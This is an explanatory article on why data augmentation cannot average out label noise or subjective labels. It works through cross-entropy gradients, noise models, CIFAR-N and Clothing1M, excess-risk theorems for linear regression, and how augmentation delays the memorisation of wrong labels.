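# Limits of data augmentation when labels are noisy and partly subjective

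## What are data augmentation, label noise and subjective labels?

Data augmentation means training a machine-learning model on altered versions of its examples, such as cropped photographs or paraphrased sentences. Label noise means recorded labels that are wrong because a person or an automatic process made a mistake. A subjective label is a judgement, such as whether a remark is rude, on which careful annotators (the people who assign labels) can differ without any of them being wrong. Each altered copy usually keeps the original's label, so augmenting a small, imperfectly labelled dataset repeats both its mistaken labels and its subjective ones.

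### Supervised learning

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples that each pair an input x, such as a photograph, with a label y, such as "chicken". A classifier is a function that turns x into a probability for every possible label, using adjustable numbers called parameters. A loss function measures how far each prediction is from the recorded label. Training takes a small batch of examples, computes which change in the parameters would lower the average loss on that batch, and adjusts them slightly in that direction. It repeats this many thousands of times. One pass through all the examples is called an epoch.

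The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded label. In an example from *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, a model gives an image a probability of 0.21 for cat, 0.69 for chicken and 0.10 for dog. The loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37, if the label is "chicken", and −log 0.10, or about 2.30, if it is "dog".

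The same example shows what a wrong label does. For each class, the slope of the loss is the predicted probability minus the target, where the target is 1 for the recorded label and 0 for the rest. With the label "chicken", the slopes are 0.21, −0.31 and 0.10. A training step moves against them, so it raises the chicken score and lowers the other two. If the image shows a chicken but somebody labelled it "dog", the slopes become 0.21, 0.69 and −0.90. The push towards "dog" is then almost three times as strong as the push towards "chicken" would have been with the right label. Cross-entropy gives the same slopes whether the label or the prediction is wrong, and a wrong label pushes harder against the right answer when the model is more confident in that answer.

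A low training loss is only a means to an end. What users want is generalisation, which is performance on new examples that played no part in training. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* compares two students who prepare for an exam with past papers. One memorises every answer and may freeze at a new question; the other picks up patterns, gets 90% on the old papers and may well get 90% on a fresh one. A model that behaves like the first student overfits: it fits its training data more closely than the underlying pattern. A sufficiently flexible model can fit even randomly assigned labels, so researchers judge a model on a separate test set. In most experiments on label noise the test labels are correct, and test accuracy therefore measures agreement with the truth. (Where the test labels themselves vary, even a perfect model falls short of 100%, a limit called the noise ceiling.)

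### Altering the input and keeping the label

Lecture slides from Duke University's *Improving Neural Network Generalization* describe the basic method of data augmentation. For each training pair (x, y), one makes k altered copies of x, labels them y and adds them to the training set, which becomes k + 1 times as large. Ten thousand photographs with four copies each become 50,000 training examples, but the labels still come from only 10,000 human judgments.

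For an image of a ship, the alteration might be a mirror reflection, which keeps the label "ship". For text, it might be a paraphrase, such as changing "The parcel came two days late" to "My package arrived two days after it should have", with both labeled "complaint". For audio, *Segment-Level Mandarin Chinese Speech-Based Cognitive Impairment Detection via an Autoencoder* (2026) turned speech into spectrograms, which show the frequencies present at each moment, and blanked out stretches of time. The masked version kept the speaker's diagnosis as its label.

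In each case, whoever chooses the alteration A assumes that it is label-preserving, meaning that it leaves the label distribution unchanged, so that P(y|x) = P(y|A(x)). Mirroring a picture of a ship preserves the label, but turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it look like a 9.

In offline augmentation, teams create and save altered copies before training, so the dataset grows by a fixed amount. In online augmentation, the program alters an example afresh each time it comes up in training and saves nothing. *DFCon* (2025), on deepfake detection, combines the two. Its team saved 21,335 altered copies of genuine images before training, then altered images at random with a fixed probability during training, using operations such as rotation or a shift of hue. Copying only the genuine images changes the balance between real and fake images in the training data, which online augmentation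 does not do by itself. Online augmentation is the general practice in facial emotion recognition, according to *Improving Facial Emotion Recognition through Dataset Merging and Balanced Training Strategies* (2026). *A Comprehensive Survey with Critical Analysis for Deepfake Speech Detection* (2024) found no earlier paper in its field that had compared the two methods.

Online augmentation can greatly increase the variety of training images. Pereira, Carneiro and Cordeiro (2022), in *A Study on the Impact of Data Augmentation*, trained networks for 200 epochs on 50,000 images. With a new alteration at every pass, this produces up to ten million different pictures from the same 50,000 labelled images, without adding any new labels.

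A few augmentation methods recur in research on noisy labels. Random crop, which keeps a randomly chosen part of the image, is among the most common. Pereira and colleagues reviewed 61 papers on noisy labels and found that cropping and flipping were the standard choice. Other methods combine many simple operations, such as rotation, shear and contrast changes, into a policy. AutoAugment uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with a reward, to find which operations in which order give the lowest loss on held-out validation data. RandAugment replaces this compute-heavy search with random selection of operations, which leaves only a small grid of settings to try. Mixup blends two images and their labels in the same proportion, so an image that is 70% ship and 30% truck gets a label that is 70% ship and 30% truck.

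*Multimodal Large Language Models for Image, Text, and Speech Data Augmentation* (2025), a survey, notes that older automatic methods for augmenting text often produced sentences that were less accurate and fluent than human writing. Large language models have largely solved the fluency problem. A user can give the model a labelled sentence and ask for paraphrases, or give it only a label and ask for new sentences to match. In the second case, the label is right only if the model wrote what the user asked for.

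### Why augmentation helps when the labels are right

Suppose most of the ships in a training set sit in the middle of the frame on blue water. A network can get a low loss by relying on the blue. Random crops and colour changes make the blue less reliable, because they move the ship within the frame and turn the water grey or green while the label stays "ship". To keep the loss low, the network has to use features that remain after these changes, such as the shape of the hull. Dive into Deep Learning's *Image Augmentation* describes the benefit as less dependence on position and less sensitivity to colour.

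Data augmentation can reduce error substantially. Krizhevsky reports in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* that an early convolutional network had a test error of 18% without augmentation and 11% with it on CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small photographs. That is about 700 fewer mistakes on the 10,000 test images.

The extra knowledge in such a result comes from whoever chose the alterations. That person knew that a ship moved to the left is still a ship, and augmentation builds this knowledge into training as an inductive bias, an assumption that favours some solutions over others. The assumption covers only which inputs share an answer, so the network still has to learn what that answer is from the labels.

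### Three kinds of label noise

Researchers describe label noise by the probability that an example of a given true class receives each possible label. The table gives invented probabilities for three classes. Each row covers one true class, and its probabilities add up to 1.

| Kind of noise | What the image shows | Recorded as cat | Recorded as dog | Recorded as fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Cat | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
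| Symmetric | Dog | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Symmetric | Fish | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Asymmetric | Cat | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Asymmetric | Dog | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Asymmetric | Fish | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Instance-dependent | Dog, sharp photograph | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Instance-dependent | Dog, dark and blurred photograph | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Symmetric noise spreads the errors evenly over the wrong classes, so with K classes and an error rate ε, each wrong class gets ε/(K − 1). Asymmetric noise sends errors to particular classes, because people are more likely to confuse a dog with a cat than with a fish (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020, *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*). An extreme version is the circular noise in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024), where all the errors in one class go to the next class on the list.

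The same error rate can be mild or severe depending on which wrong labels the errors produce. With ten classes, a 40% error rate and symmetric noise, the correct label appears 60% of the time and each wrong label about 4.4%, so the correct label is easy to identify. If every error goes to the same wrong class, the split is 60 to 40. Once the error rate exceeds 50%, that wrong class becomes the most common label, whereas under symmetric noise the correct label remains the most common until the error rate reaches 90%.

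With instance-dependent noise, the chance of an error depends on the individual image as well as its class, so a single table cannot describe the noise for the whole dataset. This is the realistic case and the hardest to analyse, and Song and colleagues observe that most existing algorithms assume it does not occur.

### Mistakes and differences of opinion

Some wrong labels are plain mistakes. In *Learning from Massive Noisy Labeled Data for Image Classification*, Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2015) collected photographs of clothes from shopping websites and took the labels from the sellers' descriptions. Some hoodies were labelled "Windbreaker". Anyone who knows the two words could see the error by looking at the photograph, and could correct it.

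One annotator may find the sentence "As I said in my last email, the deadline was Friday" rude, while another finds it brisk but perfectly polite. Rereading the sentence won't settle the disagreement. If six annotators in ten call it rude, the most informative label is arguably that 60:40 split, known as a soft label. A dataset that records only "rude" loses part of that information.

Cross-entropy loss can handle labels split between classes. Dive into Deep Learning describes a blurred photograph that is 60% likely to show a shirt and 40% likely to show a T-shirt, and explains that the expected loss is lowest when the model predicts exactly those probabilities. The same arithmetic applies to the email, even though the garment is in fact one or the other and the email has no true rudeness to discover. In practice, however, many datasets have only one label per example, and a single "not rude"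 looks the same whether the annotator held a considered minority view or misclicked.

### The datasets

Much of the evidence on noisy labels comes from a few image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in 100 finer classes. Researchers treat the official labels of both as correct and deliberately add errors. Pereira and colleagues used symmetric noise of 20%, 50% and 80%, and asymmetric noise that relabelled trucks as automobiles, birds as planes and deer as horses at a rate of 40%.

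CIFAR-N replaces these artificial errors with human ones. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the training images. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image, and one labelled each CIFAR-100 image. Clothing1M, collected by Xiao and colleagues, contains a million shop photographs in 14 classes, with a smaller set whose labels were checked by hand.

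| Label set | Classes | Source of the labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N Aggregate | 10 | Majority of three workers | 9.03% |
| CIFAR-10N Random 1, 2 and 3 | 10 | One worker per image | 17.23% to 18.12% |
| CIFAR-10N Worst | 10 | A wrong answer wherever any of the three workers gave one | 40.21% |
| CIFAR-100N | 100 | One worker per image | 40.20% |
| Clothing1M | 14 | Keywords in sellers' text | about 38% |

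The Worst set is a stress test, and its 40% error rate overstates how often people mislabel these pictures. A single worker ordinarily mislabels about 18% of them. A majority vote of three workers halves that rate, but it cannot remove errors that the workers share. The published percentages imply that all three workers gave the same wrong answer on roughly 240 images.

Human errors also depend on the image. Wei and colleagues sorted the pictures in each CIFAR-10 class into five groups of similar appearance and compared the errors in each group with artificial noise that had the same class-to-class rates. The two differed far more than would be expected by chance if only the class mattered (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶). A standard network reached 92.92% test accuracy when trained on clean labels and 77.69% when trained on the Worst set, nine points below its score with the matching artificial noise.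 Results on artificial noise may therefore overstate how well a method handles human errors.

Some of the "errors" in CIFAR-100N are debatable. When a photograph shows a man holding up a flatfish, the official label is usually "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man". Wei and colleagues count this as noise, though both are in the picture. Clothing1M has a similar problem with knitwear. About 62% of the true sweaters are labeled "Knitwear" and only 26% "Sweater", so the most common label for this class is officially wrong.

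Cropping, mirroring or recolouring a photograph of one of those sweaters gives a new picture with the same wrong label, "Knitwear". These changes affect the input x, while the error is in the label y, which raises the question of what augmentation can do about it.

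## Why do extra copies of an example not average out its label error?

Averaging more measurements improves accuracy only if their errors are separate, and altered copies of an example all share its label error. Augmentation can still limit how much that error affects a model, and linear regression is simple enough that this effect can be calculated exactly.

### Copies and raters

Suppose a school wants to know the average quality of ten essays, and a rater scores each essay once. Each score is off by a random amount with mean zero and variance 4, so a typical error is two points. If the errors are independent, the error in the mean score has variance 4/10 = 0.4.

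Someone writes nine paraphrases of each of the ten essays and gives each paraphrase the original's score. Each error now appears in ten of the 100 rows, so the sum of the errors and the number of rows both grow tenfold. The mean error doesn't change, and its variance stays at 0.4. If ten raters score each essay independently instead, the 100 rows have 100 separate errors, and the variance of the mean error falls to 4/100 = 0.04.

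Statistical software that treats the paraphrased rows as independent will also report 0.04. Its confidence intervals will be about a third as wide as they should be.

The same arithmetic applies to subjective labels. If 60% of annotators would call an email rude, a single yes-or-no label has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 around that share. Averaging ten copies of that label leaves the variance at 0.24, while averaging labels from ten annotators reduces it to 0.024.

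Adding raters does not remove a bias that they all share. If a strict marking guide makes every rater score one point too low, the mean is one point too low however many raters there are. Raters may also share errors on particular essays. Suppose half of the variance of 4 is common to everyone who reads a given essay. Ten raters then reduce the variance for that essay only to 2 + 2/10 = 2.2, and the variance of the mean to 0.22. CIFAR-10 has shared errors of this kind on roughly 240 images, for which all three of Wei and colleagues' workers chose the same wrong answer.

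### The result for linear regression

A model that predicts scores from an essay's features doesn't just average the scores, so an error in one score can change the weight on any of those features. Suppose a rater gives an essay in large type two points too many. With few essays to learn from, a regression will associate large type with high scores. Adding a copy in small type with the same inflated score weakens that association, but the score is still two points too high.

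Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022) calculated the size of this effect in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*. They take N labelled examples with d numerical features each. The label of example i is yᵢ = xᵢᵀθ* + εᵢ, where θ* holds the correct weight for every feature and the errors εᵢ are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². Each example gets α altered copies with the same label, which makes (1 + α)N rows. The excess risk is the average squared gap between the trained model's predictions and the predictions the correct weights would give, taken over all these rows.

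The alterations matter only through d_aug, the number of independent directions in which the copies' features differ from those of their originals (the rank of the matrix of differences). If the copies change only type size and margin width, each independently of the other, d_aug is 2.

Yang and colleagues compare two ways of using the copies. Ordinary augmented training fits all the rows by least squares, and its expected excess risk is

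(d − d_aug + d′)σ²/N, with d′ somewhere between 0 and d_aug.

The alternative fits only the N originals but requires the model to give every copy the same output as its original. This is the strictest form of consistency regularisation, which penalises different outputs for an input and its altered copy without using the label. Its expected excess risk is

(d − d_aug)σ²/N.

The derivation of these formulas starts with the case of no copies. Least squares replaces the list of N recorded labels with the closest list that d weights can produce, which is a projection onto a d-dimensional space. Independent noise has an expected squared length of σ² in every direction, so the projection keeps dσ² of it. Dividing by N gives an excess risk of dσ²/N.

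Requiring equal outputs for an example and its altered copies leaves only weights with no component along the altered directions, a space of d − d_aug dimensions. The correct weights are in that space because the alterations preserve the label, so the same argument gives (d − d_aug)σ²/N.

With augmented training, the list of errors has (1 + α)N entries, with each εᵢ repeated 1 + α times. This noise lies entirely in the N-dimensional space of lists that are constant across the copies of an example. Repetition raises its expected squared length to (1 + α)σ² in each direction of this space. Least squares fits the part of the noise that the d weights can reproduce. Weights that ignore the alterations make predictions that are also constant across copies, so d − d_aug dimensions fit the noise in full. (One line of the published proof gives this number as d_aug, but the final formula is correct.)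 Each of the other d_aug dimensions overlaps with the space containing the noise by a fraction between 0 and 1, and d′ is the sum of those fractions. The expected squared length of the fitted noise is therefore (1 + α)σ²(d − d_aug + d′). Dividing by the (1 + α)N rows cancels the factor 1 + α and leaves σ²(d − d_aug + d′)/N.

So the number of copies never divides σ². Augmentation can make the model more accurate by reducing the number of directions in which noise distorts it, but it cannot reduce the noise in each label. Label noise therefore "defeats" augmentation only if the aim is more accurate labels. Augmented training lowers the model's error from dσ²/N by (d_aug − d′)σ²/N, a reduction that grows in proportion to the noise. With perfect labels there would be no error to reduce, since noise is the only source of error in this setting.

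### A worked example with 30 features

Yang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with N = 50 examples, σ = 1 and d = 30 features, only five of which affect the label. Each copy doubles some features and reverses the sign of others. When these changes cover all 25 irrelevant features, d_aug is 25. Enforced equality then gives an excess risk of 5/50 = 0.10, while augmented training gives an excess risk between 0.10 and 30/50 = 0.60. The simulated risks matched the formulas.

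Where augmented training falls in that range depends on how the copies are altered. If an irrelevant feature has the value 1 in an example whose label is 2 too high, the flipped copy has the value −1 and the same error of 2. The two rows push the feature's weight in opposite directions, so their effects cancel. If the copies flip all 25 features, d′ is 0 and augmented training does as well as enforced equality.

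Doubling works much less well. The rows now pair both 1 and 2 with an error of 2, and the best-fitting weight falls only from 2 to (1 × 2 + 2 × 2)/(1 + 4) = 1.2. If the features are uncorrelated in the sample, each doubled feature adds 0.9 to d′, and doubling all 25 gives an excess risk of (5 + 22.5)/50 = 0.55. Part of this arises because the risk is also measured on the copies, where a wrong weight causes a larger error because the feature is twice as large. On the 50 original inputs alone, the excess risk would be 0.28.

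The table also includes a case where ten independent raters label each example and the model trains on the average of their labels, which cuts the noise variance from 1 to 0.1.

| Training method | Directions that absorb noise | Noise variance per label | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copies, one rater | 30 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Copies with 25 features doubled, one rater | 27.5 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Copies with 25 features flipped, one rater | 5 | 1 | 0.10 |
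| Equal outputs enforced, one rater | 5 | 1 | 0.10 |
| No copies, ten raters | 30 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Equal outputs enforced, ten raters | 5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Ten raters without augmentation give better results than one rater with the best possible augmentation, but they require 500 judgements instead of 50. The gains from the two methods multiply, because augmentation reduces the number of directions and extra raters reduce the noise in each. A team limited to 50 judgements gets a sixfold improvement from the right alterations, but further copies cannot bring the error below 0.10.

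The example favors augmentation in one respect, since whoever designed the copies knew which 25 features were irrelevant. With real photographs or essays, people know only a few of the irrelevant features, and the model still fits label noise using the rest.

### How many copies are worth making

Adding copies does not divide σ² by the number of copies, but it can change d′. Suppose each copy replaces the 25 irrelevant features with fresh random values. Each of those directions then overlaps with the repeated errors by about 1/(1 + α), so d′ is about 25/(1 + α). The excess risk is roughly 0.35 with one copy per example and roughly 0.15 with nine, and it again approaches 0.10 as the number of copies grows.

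Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026), in *Data Augmentation*, proved a general version of this pattern. They consider a space of possible prediction functions with r dimensions, of which r_inv belong to functions that the alterations leave unchanged. With n examples and |S| randomly chosen alterations applied to each, the expected squared error is of the order of

r_inv/n + r/(n|S|).

More alterations shrink only the second term. Once |S| reaches about r/r_inv, that term is no larger than the first, and further copies give almost no improvement. With 30 dimensions, five of them invariant, this turning point would be at about six alterations. The formula does not depend on the number of possible alterations, which is important for changes such as reordering a list, where there can quickly be billions. For two-class problems, the excess error rate is at most of the order of the square root of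 the same expression, so the turning point is the same.

The label-noise variance multiplies r_inv/n, which adding copies cannot reduce. The theorem covers projection estimators, a simplified version of least squares that does not correct for chance correlations between features in the sample. Tahmasebi and colleagues show that augmentation in least squares averages over the copies in the same way but also changes the estimated correlations, which makes the error harder to calculate.

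### Models that are not linear

Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019) drew the same distinction more generally in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*. Their alterations form a group, such as all rotations of an image, so every alteration can be undone. The set of all versions of one example is its orbit. For any quantity computed from an example, the total variance is the variance of its orbit average plus the average variance within an orbit. Training on all the versions removes the variance within orbits but leaves the variance between them. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) applies this split to the loss of a neural network. A label error is the same for every version of an example, so it contributes only to the variance between orbits, which augmentation does not reduce.

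In nonlinear regression, the slope of the squared loss for one example at the correct parameters is −2ε times the sensitivity of the prediction to each parameter, where ε is the example's label error. Every augmented copy has the same ε, so averaging over the copies averages the sensitivities but leaves ε unchanged. With many examples and a fixed number of parameters, Chen and colleagues find that the covariance of the estimated parameters, multiplied by the number of examples, is γ²I⁻¹ without augmentation and γ²I⁻¹ĪI⁻¹ with it. Here γ² is the noise variance, I summarises the sensitivities, and Ī is the same summary after averaging over each example's copies. Since I⁻¹ equals I⁻¹II⁻¹, augmentation replaces the middle I with the smaller Ī but does not change γ².

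In one simulation, the task was to estimate a sequence of 100 unknown means that reads the same forwards and backwards. Adding the reversed data halved the average squared error, as expected, because the symmetry leaves only 50 separate unknowns. For a small two-layer network with inputs that can rotate in a circle, the calculated efficiency gain was about half the input length, so longer inputs benefited more.

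The gain disappears if every model under consideration already ignores the alteration, which an architecture can guarantee. The copies then have the same sensitivities as the originals, so averaging over them changes nothing. Cropping falls outside the group framework because it can't be undone, but Chen and colleagues show that it still reduces variance.

### More parameters than labels

The formulas of Yang and colleagues apply only when there are enough varied rows to determine all d weights. A large neural network usually has far more parameters than labelled examples and can fit every label exactly, errors included. *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (Lin, Kaushik and colleagues, 2022) studies linear models in this overparameterised setting, with new alterations made during training.

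The simplest case is to add random Gaussian noise with variance τ² to every feature. Averaged over that noise, the squared loss for an example is

(y − xᵀθ)² + τ²‖θ‖².

The added term penalises large weights, as ridge regression does. A model often needs large weights to fit a wrong label exactly, and the penalty discourages them. This reduces the label's influence but doesn't correct it.

The penalty also shrinks correct weights. For a single feature with an average square of 1, a correct weight of 1 and τ² = 0.25, training with the added noise multiplies the estimated weight by 1/1.25 = 0.8. That reduces the variance from label noise by 36% but introduces a squared bias of 0.04, so augmentation helps only if σ²/N is above 0.04/0.36, or about 0.11. With the essay raters' variance of 4, it helps with fewer than 36 examples and harms with more. The bias arises because the added noise changes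 a feature that matters, so the label is not strictly preserved.

Other alterations have less predictable effects. Lin and colleagues find that they add a ridge-like penalty but also change the relative variance of different combinations of features. Randomly masking features tends to even out these variances, which can suppress useful patterns along with the noise. In overparameterised regression, popular alterations often add a large bias. Bias does less harm in classification, because a score that shrinks from 1 to 0.8 still gives the same class. Their experiments also showed large differences between copies saved before training and copies generated during it, even for the same kind of alteration.

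Overparameterisation therefore weakens the conclusion from the linear theorem. Copies still leave the label noise unchanged, but augmentation may reduce the noise's effect even without completely removing any direction, and it may add errors of its own.

### An argument that augmentation lowers noise tolerance

Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise*, agree that repeated alterations of n examples still leave n independent samples, but argue that augmentation also makes learning less tolerant of wrong labels. They derive an upper limit on the error after training and calculate what rate of wrong labels keeps that limit below a chosen target. Without augmentation, the tolerable rate is the target divided by the average harm that a wrong label does to the loss. With augmentation, they first subtract from the target a term proportional to the average distance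 between an input and its altered copy. For example, if the target is 0.3 and the harm per wrong label is 1, the tolerable rate is 30% without augmentation. If the subtracted term is 0.1, the rate drops to 20%.

The weak point in Zheng and Teng's argument is the distance term, which penalizes any movement of the input even if the correct label stays the same. Mirroring a photograph changes most of its pixels and so uses up much of the allowance. In the 30-feature example, flipping 25 features moves every input a long way, yet it cuts the excess risk from 0.60 to 0.10. An upper limit on error can rise while the error itself falls, and Yang and colleagues' formulas give the expected error exactly. Zheng and Teng do show that a guarantee needs some assumption about which movements preserve the label, because without one augmentation could do any amount of harm.

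### Errors that are not independent

The linear theorem assumes that label errors are independent of each other and have mean zero whatever the input. Human errors are less regular, as the relabelled CIFAR images showed. In the extreme case of adversarial noise, an opponent can choose which labels to corrupt and how. *Robustly Learning Monotone Generalized Linear Models via Data Augmentation* (2025) proves that augmentation can help even then, for models that pass a weighted sum of the features through an increasing function. The method adds Gaussian noise to the inputs and leaves all labels unchanged, including the corrupted ones. The added noise smooths the function the model has to learn, which strengthens the signal that guides training towards good weights.

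Augmentation can reduce systematic bias more easily than random error if the bias depends on something the augmentation changes. Suppose raters give higher scores to essays in neat handwriting, which is unrelated to the quality of the argument. Averaging the scores of ten raters with the same preference will not remove the bias. But if each essay is copied out in several randomly chosen handwriting styles and keeps its original score, handwriting no longer predicts the score, and a model trained on the copies is less likely to rely on it. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (2025) develops this use of augmentation for hidden confounding, where an unrecorded factor influences both the inputs and the outcomes, and contrasts it with the usual aim of reducing variance.

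A preference for long essays would be harder to remove this way, because shortening an essay usually cuts some of its argument and so may change the correct score.

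## Does augmentation stop a network from memorising wrong labels?

Augmentation usually delays memorisation without preventing it. A large enough network, trained for long enough, will learn the wrong label for an example and all its altered copies. The delay is useful because networks tend to learn correct patterns before individual errors, so training can be stopped before the network memorises the errors.

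### Why wrong labels take over late in training

With cross-entropy loss, the push on each output is the label (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability. Suppose a training set with ten classes contains 100 photographs of ships, of which 90 are labelled "ship" and ten have wrong labels. An untrained network gives every class a probability of about 0.10, so each correct label pushes the ship score up with a strength of 0.90 and each wrong label pushes it down with a strength of 0.10. The net push is 90 × 0.90 − 10 × 0.10 = 80 in favour of "ship".

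The gradients from wrong labels also point in different directions. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) explains that these gradients partly cancel early in training, while the gradients from patterns shared within a class add up.

These pushes shrink as the network learns what ships look like. If it uses only features that all 100 ships share, it must give them all the same probabilities. The loss is lowest when those are 0.90 for "ship" and 0.02 for "truck". The 90 correct labels then push the ship score up by 0.10 each, and the ten wrong labels push it down by 0.90 each. Both totals are 9, so the shared features cannot reduce the loss further.

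For a single photograph, the pushes are very unbalanced. A ship labelled "truck" still pushes its truck score up by 0.98, almost ten times the push of 0.10 from a correctly labelled ship. The network can respond only by using something specific to that photograph, such as an oddly shaped cloud. No other photograph has the same cloud, so no opposing push stops the network from linking it to "truck" and thereby memorising the label.

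*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) proves that the same sequence occurs in a linear classifier that separates two tight clusters of points. The proof assumes slightly fewer features than examples. At first, gradient descent improves the predictions even for mislabelled points. During this phase, correct labels contribute less and less to the gradient while wrong labels contribute more. The classifier eventually memorises every wrong label. A model can therefore memorise wrong labels without being deep, provided it has enough features to tell the examples apart.

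### Fitting random labels, with and without augmentation

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one, which left no pattern to learn. A small version of the image network Inception, with about 1.65 million parameters, still reached 100% training accuracy. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. On ImageNet, which has nearly 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger version fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

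Those runs did not use augmentation, but an appendix reports two that did. In each epoch, the network trained on a newly altered version of every image, with the image's random label unchanged.

| Alteration during training | Accuracy on the random training labels |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random crops | 99.93% |
| Random mirroring and rotation by up to 25 degrees | 99.28% |

The team measured the last two figures during training, on the altered images. With random rotation, almost every version is new, so the network must have learned to recognise each photograph despite the changes and attach the random label to it.

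Memorising augmented images took longer than memorising fixed ones. Zhang and colleagues trained for more epochs and raised a decay factor from 0.95 to 0.999. They call it a weight decay factor, but in their other runs they multiplied the learning rate (the size of each training step) by 0.95 after every epoch. If that is the factor they changed, the usual schedule would leave 0.6% of the initial learning rate after 100 epochs, and the slower one about 90%. Under the usual schedule, training may therefore have effectively stopped before the network could memorise the labels, although the appendix gives no figure for that case.

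With the correct labels, random crops raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.31%, and training accuracy was 100% with or without the crops. Augmentation can therefore improve generalisation even when the network fits every training label.

### Correct patterns usually come first

Real datasets mix correct and wrong labels. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training examples in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Accuracy on correctly labelled held-out images peaked before the networks fitted their training labels well, then fell as they began to fit the random ones. The boundaries between classes also became more complicated, so tiny pixel changes could alter the predicted class of more images.

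Liu and colleagues flipped 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random and trained a ResNet-34, a standard image network, tracking its predictions on the mislabelled images. For many of these images, the network first predicted the true class and later switched to the wrong label. They used this finding to design a loss that reduces the influence of wrong labels on training.

Random errors affect only the examples that carry them. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained small networks on MNIST in 89 runs. As memorisation progressed, predictions for training images depended increasingly on those images' wrong labels. For held-out images with freshly drawn wrong labels, the measured dependence stayed near zero.

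A network can, however, learn errors that follow a pattern as early as it learns correct labels. When Baygorrea and Gomes replaced every label with a random incorrect class, test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. The digit 7, for example, appeared with every label except "7", and the network learned to avoid the true class.

Most sweaters in Clothing1M are labelled "Knitwear" instead of "Sweater", which is a milder form of the same problem. The ship example suggests that a network would learn "Knitwear" first. In that case, neither augmentation nor stopping training earlier would recover "Sweater".

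### What changes when the images change every epoch

Without augmentation, a network can memorise the ship labelled "truck" from a few exact pixels. Online augmentation moves those pixels, and a crop may remove the cloud. To fit the wrong label on every version, the network needs cues that survive the alterations, or several cues that can replace one another. Finding them takes more training steps, and storing them for thousands of images takes more capacity.

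The most common augmentation for CIFAR images repeats inputs, although people often explain the benefit of augmentation by saying that the network never receives the same input twice. The usual recipe adds a border of four pixels on each side, takes a random crop of the original size and mirrors it half the time. The 9 × 9 possible positions and two orientations give 162 versions of each image. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) used this recipe in runs of 4,000 epochs, so each version came up about 25 times. Richer policies produce far more variety, but the result with random rotation shows that variety alone doesn't prevent memorisation.

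Arpit and colleagues compared several other ways of slowing memorisation, including adding random noise to the inputs. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each training step, worked best, especially when combined with training on small adversarial changes to the images. Dropout reduced the fit to random labels with little loss of accuracy on real ones. The comparison didn't include crops or mirroring.

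### How augmentation moves the point of perfect fit

The size of a network partly determines whether augmentation prevents memorisation or only delays it. Nakkiran and colleagues trained networks of the same design but different widths. As width increased, test error first fell, then rose to a peak, then fell again, a pattern known as double descent. The peak lay near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network is just large enough to fit all its training labels. The peak was most pronounced when some labels were wrong.

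Their informal explanation is that a network at the threshold has effectively only one way to fit the data, so fitting even a few wrong labels spoils its predictions elsewhere. A much larger network can fit the same labels in many ways, and training tends to find one in which the wrong labels do less damage.

In one experiment, researchers trained five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with 0%, 10% or 20% wrong labels, both with and without augmentation (crops and mirroring). All versions of an image kept the same label, right or wrong. With augmentation, networks had to be wider to fit the training data perfectly, and the error peak also moved to wider networks. Adding wrong labels also increased the width needed for a perfect fit.

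This shift prevents a network that was only just wide enough to memorise everything from fitting all its labels in the same training time. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) shows that the labels such a network fails to fit are mostly the wrong ones. On CIFAR-100, small convolutional networks fitted mostly the correctly labelled images and had close to zero accuracy on the wrong labels, while larger networks fitted both.

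A much wider network still has spare capacity after the shift. In Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments with 20% wrong labels, large ResNets trained with augmentation still reached almost zero training error.

Networks between these sizes are harder to predict. One that was past the old peak may now be at the new one, which could raise its test error. Nakkiran and colleagues found a comparable effect with real extra data. Some translation models did worse after training on 18,000 sentence pairs than on 4,000, because fitting the larger set required a larger model. Augmentation might have the same effect, but this needs checking because better generalisation may outweigh the shift.

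### Why the stopping point matters

Suppose a network begins to memorise wrong labels after 30 epochs without augmentation and after 100 with it (invented figures). Augmentation would appear to prevent memorisation in a run of 60 epochs, but both versions would memorise the errors in a run of 500. Augmentation lengthens the safe period, and early stopping ends training within it. A team that augments heavily but trains until the loss reaches zero may lose most of the benefit.

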